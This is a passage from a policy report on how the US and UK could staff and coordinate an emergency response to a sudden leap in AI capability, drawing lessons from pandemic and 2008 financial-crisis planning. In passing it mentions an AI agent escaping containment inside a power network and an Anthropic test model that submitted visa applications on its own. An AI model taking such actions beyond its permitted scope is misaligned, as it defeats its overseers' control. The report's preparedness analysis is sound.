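| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The government and the home employer can share the cost | Excludes for-profit companies |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Open to people from private companies | They may not do work that regular staff already do |
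| Schedule A appointment | Few limits on the work | No cost sharing, so the expert may take a large pay cut |

Even these faster routes routinely take three to six months. A Secret security clearance usually takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take from six months to more than a year. Many of the best AI researchers in the US are not citizens and generally cannot get a clearance. Past drug use may disqualify others or discourage them from applying, which is a particular problem for recruiters in Silicon Valley.

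An earlier hypothetical example allowed 30 days for hiring, which lengthened the response from 25 days to 55. If hiring takes three to six months instead, the response takes roughly 115 to 205 days. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every seven months, it would grow by about 45% in 115 days and nearly double in 205. By then, the developer would probably have replaced the model the visitors were assessing.

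Officials could save time by keeping some of the work unclassified, as CAISI does. But the benchmark that determines whether Executive Order 14409 covers a model is classified, so an expert without a clearance could not run it.

### The proposed reserve

The institute's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. Before any crisis, the government would choose experts from companies, universities and non-profits and give them security clearances. They would train together regularly but keep their normal jobs until called up. Like military reservists, they would be paid and their jobs would be legally protected. Each would serve as a "special government employee", a status for people the government expects to work no more than 130 days in a year. The institute suggests that the corps could be based at the White House, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security or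 NIST.

A reserve has to be much larger than the team it is meant to supply. To take invented numbers, suppose officials need 12 model evaluators, half of the reservists can leave their jobs at short notice, and 60% of those have no disqualifying interest in the company concerned. Only 30% of the reservists are then usable, so the reserve needs 40 evaluators. Covering all eight categories at that size would take 320 people. In practice, the share who can leave their jobs could easily be lower than half. The institute points out that an employer may be least willing to lend its experts during a crisis, when it needs them itself.

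The report also proposes cheaper steps. Agencies could list the AI experts they already employ and the clearances those experts hold. This would cost very little and might show that an agency's only expert on some subject was about to retire. Agencies could also add crisis clauses to existing contracts and keep specialists on "zero-hour" retainers, which let an agency call them in without negotiating terms. They could use interim clearances more often, and hire recruiters who can tell a good AI security researcher from a bad one.

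### What has the US built since?

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. It aimed mainly to speed up the military's and intelligence agencies' use of AI while protecting models from foreign theft, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). It also directed the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal human resources agency, to create an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve", a vetted pool of outside experts whom the government could call on. This is close to the institute's main idea.

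It is unclear whether the reserve has any members yet. Its usefulness will depend on details such as how members are vetted. If vetting includes a full Top Secret investigation, experts recruited this autumn might not be ready until late 2027. Without one, they could start sooner but might not be allowed to see the evidence.

US Tech Force is further along. OPM launched it in December 2025 to recruit technologists for fixed tours in government, according to The Washington Stand's *New Trump ‘Tech Force’ to Recruit Silicon Valley Stars* (2025). Executive Order 14409 told OPM to use it to hire more cybersecurity specialists. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, also plans to rely on it heavily. But Tech Force recruits are meant to modernise the government's own technology. They would be useful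 in an emergency because they already have passes and accounts, though reassigning them would leave their other work undone.

Private organisations have tried to fill some of the gap. In June 2026 Horizon launched an AI Rapid Response Fellowship to place technical and policy experts in federal offices faster than usual. A fellowship can start sooner than a new federal programme, but an outside group that chooses the fellows has some influence over which views officials hear.

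### Experts with a stake in the answer

The people who understand a frontier model best usually have a financial stake in the company that made it, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that many experts hold stock options or similar interests. Federal criminal law bars officials, including special government employees, from working on matters that directly affect their finances unless they get a waiver. An engineer could sell the shares first, but few people will give up shares that may be most of their wealth for six weeks of public service. Restrictions on later employment can also last far longer than the service.

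Keeping experts away from their own employer's models would not be enough to prevent conflicts of interest, because there are so few frontier companies that a finding against one affects the value of the others. An OpenAI engineer who judged an Anthropic model too dangerous to release might be right, but the judgment would also help OpenAI. The engineer would also leave with detailed knowledge of a competitor's methods.

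The Intergovernmental Personnel Act excludes for-profit companies, which is a crude screen against conflicts of interest. It keeps out the experts with the largest conflicts, but also those with the most recent knowledge. The institute suggests that Congress could open the act to private companies if it added safeguards against undue influence.

It would probably be better for company engineers to explain the model and for people without a financial stake to run the tests and write the conclusions. Universities, non-profit research groups, and federally funded centres such as MITRE and RAND could supply many of these people. But such organisations are not always independent either. The institute names Redwood Research as a non-profit with essential expertise, and OpenAI chose Redwood as one of its two outside investigators after the July break-in. If the government had wanted its own investigation,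 it might have found that OpenAI had already hired the obvious candidates.

### Who is responsible in Washington?

Executive Order 14409 and NSPM-11 gave AI security work to many agencies without naming a lead agency for an emergency. Horizon mapped the roles in June 2026:

- *The Treasury* leads the clearinghouse for software flaws and co-leads work on the classified benchmark and the framework for pre-release access. It was not publicly known which of its offices would do the work.
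- *The NSA* director decides which models are covered. The agency has some of the government's best cyber specialists.
- *The National Cyber Director* must be consulted on almost every step of the order, but has a small staff.
- *The Commerce Department* contains CAISI, which has the testing agreements, and the bureau that controls exports. It has only a consulting role under the order and none under the memorandum.
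- *The National Security Council* would traditionally coordinate a response across agencies. The order gives it no role. Under NSPM-11, the national security adviser reviews several documents before publication. In June that was Marco Rubio, who was also secretary of state.

The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, reportedly did much of the coordinating in the spring. She has the president's confidence, which a committee might not have, but she also has many other responsibilities.

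The next table lists the same agencies by the work an emergency would require. The last column is an interpretation of the June documents.

| Task | Who could claim it | Overlap or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Test a model's hacking ability | NSA, CISA, Treasury, CAISI | Overlap |
| Test for biological or chemical dangers | CAISI, national laboratories | The June order assigns it to nobody |
| Judge whether a model is speeding up AI research | CAISI, possibly the NSA | Gap |
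| Get software repaired | Treasury, CISA | Overlap, though the order tells them to consult |
| Restrict a model | Commerce, through export controls | Commerce has the power but no lead role |
| Settle a dispute between agencies | Chief of staff, National Security Council | Nobody named in advance |

Some overlap is useful because officials can be more confident in a result if the NSA and CAISI test a model separately and agree. OpenAI and others in the industry want a civilian agency to run the evaluations, and the dispute is partly over who can see and challenge the results. But overlap causes trouble when the testers disagree and nobody is responsible for choosing between them. Suppose the NSA judged a model safe because it performed modestly at hacking, while CAISI found that it could guide a novice through making a toxin. The NSA's finding would decide whether the model was covered, and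 the order provides no way for CAISI's finding to affect that decision.

The gap in biology may matter soon. Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser on AI, expects a surprise in biology comparable to Mythos, although many experts are sceptical. Officials have considered moving responsibility for assessing such risks before. In mid-2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, suggested that the departments of energy and defence and the intelligence agencies could evaluate AI's chemical, biological and nuclear risks. NSPM-11 asks the Energy Department for an AI "test range", but only for national security uses of AI.

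### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal work on AI, 75 days after OpenAI disclosed the July break-in. He named it the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it;
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law;
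- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer;
- Scott Kupor of OPM.

Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members of the Super Intelligence Force, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The force reports to Trump and Wiles and is supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies.

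The choice of leaders fills some of the gaps. Clayton can draw on intelligence about foreign models, and NSPM-11 had already put him in charge of setting priorities on that subject. Kupor is responsible for both Tech Force and the expert reserve, so the person who has to find the experts will hear directly what the others need. But Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no statutory authority. It can advise and coordinate, but only an official with the relevant legal power can issue an order. The commerce secretary would have to order any repeat of the June export controls, and was not among the members named at the launch.

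The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days to work out how the government should handle rapid advances in AI. It also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, gives the report's three subjects:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure;
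- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, which can help or harm;
- "model control and accountability".

Executive Order 14409 mostly left out the second and third subjects. The choice of authors is less reassuring. The council's co-chair, David Sacks, reportedly intervened to delay the first draft of that order. Its members include the investor Marc Andreessen and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells chips to frontier developers and signed the September accord on self-policing. The council's members know the industry well, but some would lose money if the government slowed it down.

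*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) names the leaders of two pieces of work. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the September accord. Michael is building a system through which AI companies would warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. In the week of the meeting, the four leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

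The reporting system could fix the failure of July, when nothing guaranteed that anyone in government would hear from OpenAI. But the warning sets no deadline for notification, and the White House says participants in the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Nearly all the examples of what the system would cover are incidents. A company whose new model behaved perfectly and could do most of its researchers' work might reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report, unless Michael's team includes new capabilities among the "other issues".

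The 120 days end on 12 February 2027. Until then, the force's known output is limited to a charter, the commissioned report, the working group and the warning. If the research model appeared in January, Clayton would be the natural person to call, which is an improvement on July. He would then have to find a department with the legal power to act, and his own force's advice would not yet be due.

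Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, expects the task force to leave much of the assessment to industry. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he predicts that Clayton will let the six companies behind the accord form a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that sets rules for its members. Clayton oversaw a similar body for stockbrokers when he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission.

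Nguyen supports the idea but doubts that anyone will trust the companies to define safety and judge themselves by that definition. The stockbrokers' body has thousands of members and independent directors, whereas six companies could easily agree on a lenient standard. He wants an outside institution such as Sandia National Laboratories to help choose what to measure, and seats for public-interest groups, government laboratories and companies that use frontier models. He would also give foreign bodies such as AISI a way to comment. These changes would improve routine standards but would help less in an emergency, because a body with that many members would be slow to agree.

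### How the UK would decide

The British government assigns each major type of risk to one department before an emergency occurs. That department is responsible for planning, response and recovery. If it isn't obvious which department should lead, the Cabinet Office can decide.

In serious emergencies, ministers meet in COBR, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. The prime minister or another senior minister chairs the meeting. Officials first agree on a single account of what is known, so that ministers do not spend the meeting arguing over different figures. COBR has no legal powers of its own, so ministers use theirs to carry out its decisions. They can act after the meeting because the departments concerned were there to agree to the decision.

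Scientific advice usually comes from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which the government's chief scientific adviser normally chairs. Its membership changes with the emergency. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011 it needed experts on reactors and radiation, and in a pandemic it needs epidemiologists. SAGE gives COBR an agreed scientific view, including how uncertain it is, and ministers decide what to do. To help address conflicts of interest, the government published a register of SAGE participants' interests during COVID-19.

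This separation between advice and decision would suit a dispute over a frontier model. SAGE could tell ministers that the chance of a serious danger was between 5% and 40%, and explain why its members disagreed, while leaving ministers to decide whether a two-week delay was justified. AISI's move to the Cabinet Office also put the country's best AI testers in the same department as COBR. By contrast, a CAISI scientist with an alarming result has to get it through NIST and the Commerce Department before it reaches the White House.

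The UK system still has weak points for AI. A dangerous model could fall to the Home Office if criminals were using it, to the health department if it could design a virus, or to the Cabinet Office if it had escaped control. A leap may raise all three possibilities on the same day. SAGE usually relies on outside academics, many of whom would have no security clearance and no access to an unreleased model. Others would have consulted for its developer. COBR can only choose among the options available to ministers, who have few for dealing with an uncooperative American company.

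### A line to Beijing

A leap in AI capability in either the US or China, the two leading AI countries, could alarm the other even if nobody intended harm. If Chinese officials saw an American AI agent inside a power company's network, they might mistake a containment failure for an attack. US officials would face the same problem with a Chinese agent.

The US and China took a first step in September 2026. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI was a subject of Xi Jinping's three-day visit to the White House. The US then announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios.

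It is unclear whether the channel is operating. To use it in an emergency, each side would need a named office with staff on duty, an agreed definition of an incident, and permission to admit that a national company had lost control of something. Permission is likely to be the hardest to get, since the message could reveal what the company's model can do. Even if the line works, the other government may not answer. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined the call.

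## What does pandemic planning teach?

COVID-19 tested emergency planning harder than any AI event has so far. Several governments had written and rehearsed pandemic plans that won praise, and in 2020 they found out which parts worked.

### Britain planned for influenza

Hallett (2024), the chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in *Module 1 report* that the UK had been ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency, let alone the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2019 people in the UK and abroad had widely believed that it was among the countries best prepared for a pandemic.

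The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with just one type of pandemic, influenza. It paid too little attention to prevention, and officials virtually abandoned it when COVID-19 arrived. They also had no system of testing, contact tracing and isolation that they could expand quickly. Hallett accepts that influenza was the biggest predictable disease risk and deserved priority, but not to the near exclusion of everything else. Coronaviruses had caused three of the four large outbreaks this century that stopped short of a pandemic, and an expert witness said that a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020.

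American planners may be making a similar mistake with AI. Executive Order 14409 followed a leap in AI's hacking ability, and its classified benchmark measures only hacking.

British officials had rehearsed for pandemics many times. Exercise Cygnus simulated severe influenza in 2016, and officials concluded that the country's preparations were insufficient. Exercise Alice, earlier that year, simulated an outbreak of the coronavirus disease MERS, and officials recommended work on quarantine and self-isolation. Hallett found that governments had not learned enough from their exercises. She wants a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. She also wants governments to publish a report within three months of any emergency exercise and an action plan within six, so that outsiders can see which lessons officials have ignored.

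Ministers also heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and did not question it enough. Advisers lacked the freedom to dissent, and "groupthink" often weakened their advice. Hallett recommends regularly using "red teams" of outsiders to challenge the evidence and the plan. This matters for AI because SAGE, the UK's scientific advisory group, gives ministers a single agreed view. Agreement saves time in a crisis, but ministers also need to hear from a lone adviser who thinks a model is far more dangerous than the others do.

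Hallett recommended that the government stop putting one department in charge of preparing for emergencies that affect the whole of society. The government has kept this practice, but under the Resilience Action Plan (UK Government, 2025) the Cabinet Office shares the leadership for the most serious risks. Eight standing panels of outside experts now challenge the national risk assessment, which officials update several times a year. A National Situation Centre, set up in 2021, can use more than 700 data sets to analyse a crisis at short notice. These changes address several of Hallett's criticisms, but no emergency on the scale of COVID-19 has tested them yet.

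### The American playbook and Crimson Contagion

The US had a pandemic playbook and had recently held a rehearsal. The Obama White House had left its successors the playbook, which covered the early response to dangerous outbreaks. It listed the questions officials should ask at each stage, such as whether health workers had enough protective equipment, and the agencies responsible for each decision. It also included novel coronaviruses among the possible threats.

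Trump's officials received a briefing on the playbook during his first year in office. Politico later reported that it had been "thrown onto a shelf", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team*. The administration said in 2020 that newer biodefence policies had replaced the playbook.

Crimson Contagion was a series of exercises that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran in 2019. The main one took place on 13–16 August, according to the City of Chicago (2019). In the scenario, tourists spread a pandemic influenza from China, and officials expected 110 million Americans to fall ill. HuffPost reported that more than a dozen federal agencies took part, along with several states and hospitals. An encyclopedia article, *Crimson Contagion*, puts the scenario's toll at 7.7 million people in hospital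 and 586,000 dead. It says the main findings were that the federal government lacked the money to respond to a severe influenza pandemic, and that participants were unsure which agency did what and what information to pass on.

HHS had a draft report by October 2019, but its final *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) is dated January 2020, after the real outbreak had begun. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention learned of the outbreak 136 days after the exercise ended, on 30 December 2019 according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022).

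That was too little time to rebuild a national supply of masks, but officials could have decided which agency was in charge. HuffPost reported that the New York Times had found the administration did little about many of the lessons. The main federal agencies had developed a range of joint plans for biological incidents, according to GAO's *Biodefense* (2021), so a lack of plans was not the problem.

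### Did preparedness scores predict deaths?

The Global Health Security Index ranked 195 countries in October 2019 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The US came first and the UK second. The US later reported over a million COVID-19 deaths, more than any other country, and the UK's official death toll had passed 225,000 by June 2023.

Researchers disagree about how to read this mismatch. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared 177 countries in a 2022 *Lancet* paper and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and rates of infection or death among the infected. Infection rates were lower where people trusted their government and each other. Ledesma and colleagues argued in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023 that a fair comparison must allow for under-reporting and age, because a country that records one death in five looks five times safer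 than it is, and COVID-19 killed far more old people than young ones. After adjusting for both, they found that countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality.

Their method is fairer to the index, but it shows only a tendency across many countries. The US still fared worse than many countries that scored below it. The index mostly measured things a government had, such as laboratories, laws and plans, and could not measure whether its leaders would use them. A ranking of AI readiness that counted testers and laws would have the same weakness.

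### How the World Health Organization declares an emergency

The World Health Organization (WHO) acts under the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries. Its director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" if an event meets three criteria:

- It is extraordinary.
- It puts other countries at risk through the international spread of disease.
- It may require a coordinated international response.

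The WHO's director-general consults the affected country and normally takes advice from a committee of outside experts before deciding whether to declare an emergency. When the committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020, it was divided, and the director-general did not declare an emergency until 30 January, after it had met again. In that week confirmed cases rose from 581 to 7,818. Many governments still waited to act until after 11 March, when the WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic, although the word had no legal force under the regulations.

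Amendments to the International Health Regulations, in force since September 2025, add a higher alert level called the "pandemic emergency". It covers a disease that is, or is at high risk of, spreading widely across countries, overwhelming health systems and causing serious social or economic disruption. The US rejected the amendments.

The WHO moved much faster on Ebola in 2026. On 17 May the director-general declared an emergency before convening the committee, which no predecessor had done, according to the WHO (2026). The committee met two days later and agreed. At the time, laboratories had confirmed only eight cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and two in Uganda. But eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive and clusters of deaths were appearing in several areas, so the outbreak was probably much larger (WHO, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*,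 2026).

The quick declaration did not contain the disease. By 24 November the Congo had reported over 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026). The virus had been circulating for some time before anyone detected it. The fighting there obstructed health workers, and this species of Ebola virus had no approved vaccine. The committee's delay in 2020 lasted a week, but removing that delay helps only if detection is early and a response is ready.

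### What governments can prepare in advance

*Standing surveillance* gives officials a baseline before a crisis. A review of the 2014 Ebola response found weaknesses even in measuring how fast the virus was spreading, according to Pulse Uganda. Hallett recommends "hibernated" studies, which researchers design in advance and can adapt quickly to a new outbreak. An AI equivalent would be a set of tests that AISI or CAISI could start the day they gained access to a new model, with the secure computers and legal agreements already in place.

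Building the ability to respond can be more useful than stockpiling goods. A vaccine platform is a method of making vaccines that scientists can adapt to a new virus by changing one component. Researchers had worked for years on one such platform, mRNA, so the first volunteer received a COVID-19 vaccine 66 days after scientists in China published the virus's genome. The UK is putting over £1 billion into high-containment laboratories and up to £520 million into life sciences manufacturing.

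Even a general ability may not cover the next threat. Vaccines exist for the Zaire species of Ebola virus but not for the species that spread in 2026. The 100 Days Mission aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of such an emergency, and IPPS's *Day Zero* (2026) counts those days from 17 May. On 25 November, day 192, the WHO was still calling for faster clinical trials. For AI, the nearest equivalent to a platform is probably a standing team of engineers who can find and repair flaws in unfamiliar software, but such a team would be little help against a model that could design biological viruses.

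Contracts agreed in advance save weeks of negotiation, but they can commit a government to a response it no longer needs. The UK had agreements with two manufacturers for influenza vaccine that took effect when the WHO declared a swine flu pandemic in June 2009. Swine flu turned out to do less harm than a typical influenza season, and the government had ordered far more vaccine than it could use. Only one of the contracts had a break clause. A government that reserves computing power or outside experts for an AI emergency would want a break clause in its contracts.

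### An office that Congress created and the White House emptied

A permanent coordinating office can keep this work going between emergencies. Congress created one in 2022 through the PREVENT Pandemics Act, partly because of mistakes in handling COVID-19. The Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy advises the president, clarifies which agency does what and runs drills. Before it lost its staff, it led the domestic response to bird flu and wrote a new playbook for outbreaks. Some proposals for an AI office copy its design.

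| Date | State of the office |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Between 15 and just over 20 staff, depending on the source |
| January 2025 | The new Trump administration inherits six |
| End of June 2025 | All six have left |
| July 2026 | Sara Brenner, a health official, arrives to lead it |
| 30 November 2026 | Brenner also becomes acting head of the Food and Drug Administration |

A former leader of the White House pandemic office described in Think Global Health how it lost its staff, and NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* covered its partial return. Brenner was the office's only staff member in July, though the National Security Council had a separate specialist in biological threats. A former White House official told NOTUS that nobody could run the office "as an army of one". ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis*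 (2026) reported Brenner's new job. It is unclear whether she still runs the pandemic office.

Congress required the office by law, but it still lost all its staff. The playbook went to the National Security Council in 2025. One former official believed that the administration had since consulted it but did not know how closely officials were following it. In 2025 Trump also ordered new guidelines on research that makes pathogens more dangerous, with deadlines of 90, 120 and 180 days. They were still unpublished more than a year later, and a former official blamed constant turnover among the staff responsible.

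The White House says that three of its councils now share the office's work. KFF's *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026) found that, without the office, the US funded the 2026 Ebola response at least as quickly as in earlier outbreaks. The effect of the wider reorganisation is unknown. Even so, in September the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) urged Trump to restore White House capacity before the next biological crisis. An AI office would face the same risk, because a president who does not want it can leave its posts vacant.

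### Where the comparison with AI fails

A leap in AI capability should be easier to find than a new virus, which can emerge almost anywhere, because the leap will probably begin inside one of a few companies whose locations officials already know. But a company can keep a model secret, whereas sick people go to hospitals even when their government wants to hide an outbreak. Hallett notes that countries have little incentive to report outbreaks, because doing so can damage their economies and reputations. A developer has similar worries, and may also want to use the model in secret to build its successor.

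Publicly announcing a leap in AI capability can prompt rivals to copy it, a risk that has little parallel in pandemic planning. When the WHO publishes case numbers for an epidemic, doctors elsewhere can prepare, and few people will try to cause one. If a government announces that a company has automated most of its research, competitors and foreign states learn that this is possible and have a reason to do the same. Officials may therefore have to warn hospitals and banks without saying much about the model.

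Akash Wasil, who also led the 2024 paper on AI emergency preparedness, raises other differences in *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, published in Georgetown Security Studies Review. Scientists understand pathogens much better than frontier models, and dangerous biological research is already regulated. Biological threats also resemble each other more than AI threats do. The same office might have to handle a terrorist's use of a model, a model that had escaped control and a foreign government's unsafe system, and each would need different experts. Wasil still thinks drills, clear roles and direct access to the president would help with all of them.

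The case count may be the hardest part of pandemic planning to replace when planning for AI. Epidemiologists can use it to estimate how fast a disease is spreading and what share of infected people die, and they can revise both figures daily. A leap in AI capability that has harmed nobody produces no cases, so officials have test results instead, which are much harder to turn into a forecast. The WHO could infer a large hidden outbreak from eight positive samples out of 13. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview got further through a simulated attack than any earlier model, but no one could work out from that how many hospitals were in danger.

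## What does financial-crisis planning teach?

Unlike the British officials who had prepared for the wrong pandemic, the US Treasury in 2008 prepared for roughly the financial crisis that occurred. But it had no legal power to carry out its plan and did not ask Congress for that power until the crisis had arrived.

### The "Break the Glass" plan

Henry Paulson became Treasury secretary in mid-2006 and soon told his staff to prepare for a financial shock. In February 2008 he asked them to work out options with the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, according to *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (2018) by Jester, Nason and Norton, who all worked on the rescue at the Treasury. After the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in mid-March, two officials, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, wrote a memo called "Break the Glass: Bank Recapitalization Plan". Swagel recalls in *The Financial Crisis* (2009)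 that it went through more than a dozen versions in March and April. In April Paulson took both men to discuss it with the Federal Reserve's chairman, Ben Bernanke, according to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*.

Banks were losing money on mortgages and had too little capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses. The memo listed four things the government could do:

- buy the banks' bad assets;
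- insure those assets against further losses;
- buy stakes in the banks;
- refinance risky mortgages into government-guaranteed loans.

Kashkari and Swagel envisioned a $500 billion fund. All four options needed new legislation, and the economy was still growing. Swagel thought Congress would agree only once Paulson and Bernanke could say that collapse was close, and by then it might be too late. Jester and colleagues add that officials feared a refusal from Congress would cause the panic they wanted to prevent.

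| Date (2008) | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 September | The investment bank Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy |
| 18 September | Paulson and Bernanke ask congressional leaders for $700 billion |
| 20 September | The Treasury sends Congress a three-page proposal |
| 29 September | The House rejects the bill by 228 to 205, and US shares fall almost 9% |
| 3 October | The House passes an amended bill by 263 to 171, and President Bush signs it |
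| 14 October | The Treasury announces a $250 billion programme to buy stakes in banks |

The memo shaped the law a good deal. Paulson asked for the first option, buying bad assets, partly because House Republicans would never have voted for the government to own banks. But the law also let him buy "any other financial instrument" if he judged it necessary for stability and had consulted Bernanke. He needed that clause within days, because banks held more than 20,000 kinds of mortgage security and the Treasury could not have run even a test auction until December. The Treasury bought stakes in banks instead. It eventually put capital into nearly 700 lenders, according to Brookings (2018).

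When Lehman fell, officials had their options ready but had not worked out the details. They took four days in October to finish the terms for buying stakes in banks. They also had to make those terms attractive, because no law let them force a bank to take the money. Healthy banks could join too, so accepting capital did not mark a bank as weak. Governments could similarly test every frontier AI model routinely, so that nobody would take a visit from testers as a sign that a developer had found something alarming.

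### Would draft AI laws help?

The closest AI counterpart to the memo is draft legislation kept ready for an emergency. Congress already has some, including the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act. In 2008, however, the delay came from the need to find votes. The House changed its mind four days after a fall in share prices that wiped out more than $1 trillion. Nothing so visible would happen if a company privately discovered that its new model could do most of its researchers' work. Members would have to rely on officials' descriptions of classified or confidential test results. A draft law is therefore likely to be more useful after a damaging attack than after a leap that has harmed nobody.

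The 2008 law also has lessons for drafting. If it had covered only mortgage assets, Paulson would have had to return to Congress or continue with a plan his staff no longer thought would work. An AI law that covered only public products would cause similar trouble if the dangerous model were used only internally. But broad powers need limits from the start. The Treasury's three-page proposal caused an uproar because it would have barred courts from reviewing the secretary's decisions. Congress added a special inspector general and an oversight panel, and held back half of the $700 billion until a further vote.

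### The Fed's emergency lending power

The Fed could act before Congress did because it already had an emergency power. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets it lend outside the banking system in "unusual and exigent circumstances" if at least five members of its board agree. In 2008 it could lend to a single company that offered adequate security and could not borrow elsewhere. It used the power to support the sale of Bear Stearns in March and to rescue the insurer AIG in September. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* concludes that these conditions placed few limits on the Fed that year.

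The New York Fed's lawyers prepared paperwork for emergencies in the *Doomsday Book* (2006), which collected template loan agreements, draft board resolutions and decades of legal memos, with copies on CD-ROM in case the network failed. A 1999 memo in the book covered lending to a firm through another bank. The New York Fed used this method in March 2008, when it lent money to JPMorgan Chase, which passed it to Bear Stearns. According to Kuvvet, Timothy Geithner, who then ran the New York Fed, wrote that its top lawyer had got the idea by "taking a page from the Doomsday Book".

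US agencies could write an AI version now, without waiting for Congress. It might contain a template demand for information under the Defense Production Act and a legal opinion on whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. That unsettled question was behind the June 2026 letter to Anthropic. Preparing the file would take little more than lawyers' time, but it could not give agencies new legal powers.

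Congress narrowed section 13(3) in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Fed now needs the Treasury secretary's approval, may not lend to insolvent firms, and must open its programmes to a broad class of borrowers. The St. Louis Fed's *The Fed's Emergency Lending Powers Explained* traces the last restriction to loans like the one to AIG. Congress also barred the Treasury from using its exchange-rate fund to guarantee money market funds, which the Treasury had done in September 2008, according to Brookings (2018).

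An AI law could copy the requirement for a second official's consent, which the AI Kill Switch Act lacks. This would make it harder for a minister favoured by the president to punish a disliked company. But the rule against singling out one company would be useless if only one company had the dangerous model.

### The bank stress tests of 2009

By early 2009, investors still did not know which banks could survive. On 10 February the new administration announced a test of what banks would need to keep lending through a severe downturn, in the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Plan* (2009). It worked in five steps:

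1. Supervisors wrote two economic scenarios for 2009 and 2010, one expected and one worse, and gave both to the 19 largest bank groups.
2. Each bank estimated its losses and income under both scenarios.
3. More than 150 supervisors, economists and analysts checked the estimates and changed those they did not believe.
4. Supervisors calculated how much more capital each bank needed to remain sound after the worse scenario.
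5. They published the results, and banks that fell short had six months to raise the money from investors or take it from the Treasury.

The results came out on 7 May, 86 days after the announcement. The 19 banks could lose about $600 billion in the worse scenario, and ten of them needed a total of $75 billion more capital. Most raised it privately. Investors believed the results partly because supervisors had published figures for each bank, and partly because the Treasury had money for any that fell short of capital. The scenario was not especially harsh, since it assumed average unemployment of 8.9% in 2009 and the actual figure was 9.3%.

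An AI version would test the services that a leap might endanger, such as hospitals and power companies. Regulators could ask each one to assume that attackers had an AI model with a given level of ability, and then check whether it could repair its systems in time. The figures below are invented and describe one hospital that must finish its repairs within two weeks.

| | Expected scenario | Worse scenario |
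|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws the attackers' model can find | 40 | 100 |
| Repairs needed per week | 20 | 50 |
| Repairs the hospital can make per week | 8 | 8 |
| Weekly shortfall | 12 | 42 |

If a borrowed engineer can make two repairs a week, the hospital needs 6 extra engineers in the expected scenario and 21 in the worse one. Fifty such hospitals would need 300 or 1,050. Those totals would be too high if many of the hospitals ran the same software, since one repair could then serve them all. A government could judge the surge capacity it needs far better from even a rough total than from a general promise of support.

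Regulators would have to publish only totals and send the details to the hospitals, because attackers would use individual hospitals' results to choose targets. They would need to set scenarios well beyond current models and repeat the test often. If the results took 86 days, as they did in the 2009 bank stress test, models could surpass those assumed in the scenario. Hospitals that failed would also need money or engineers, because the test would only identify which ones were vulnerable.

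### Were living wills used in 2023?

Lehman's disorderly bankruptcy led Congress to require large banks to write "living wills", which explain how they could fail quickly without bringing down the financial system. A bank sets out which parts of its business are essential, how they depend on each other, and how to sell or close them. The Fed and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, can reject a plan they do not find credible. If the bank does not fix it, they can restrict its growth and eventually make it sell businesses. In 2016 they rejected the plans of five of the eight largest US banks.

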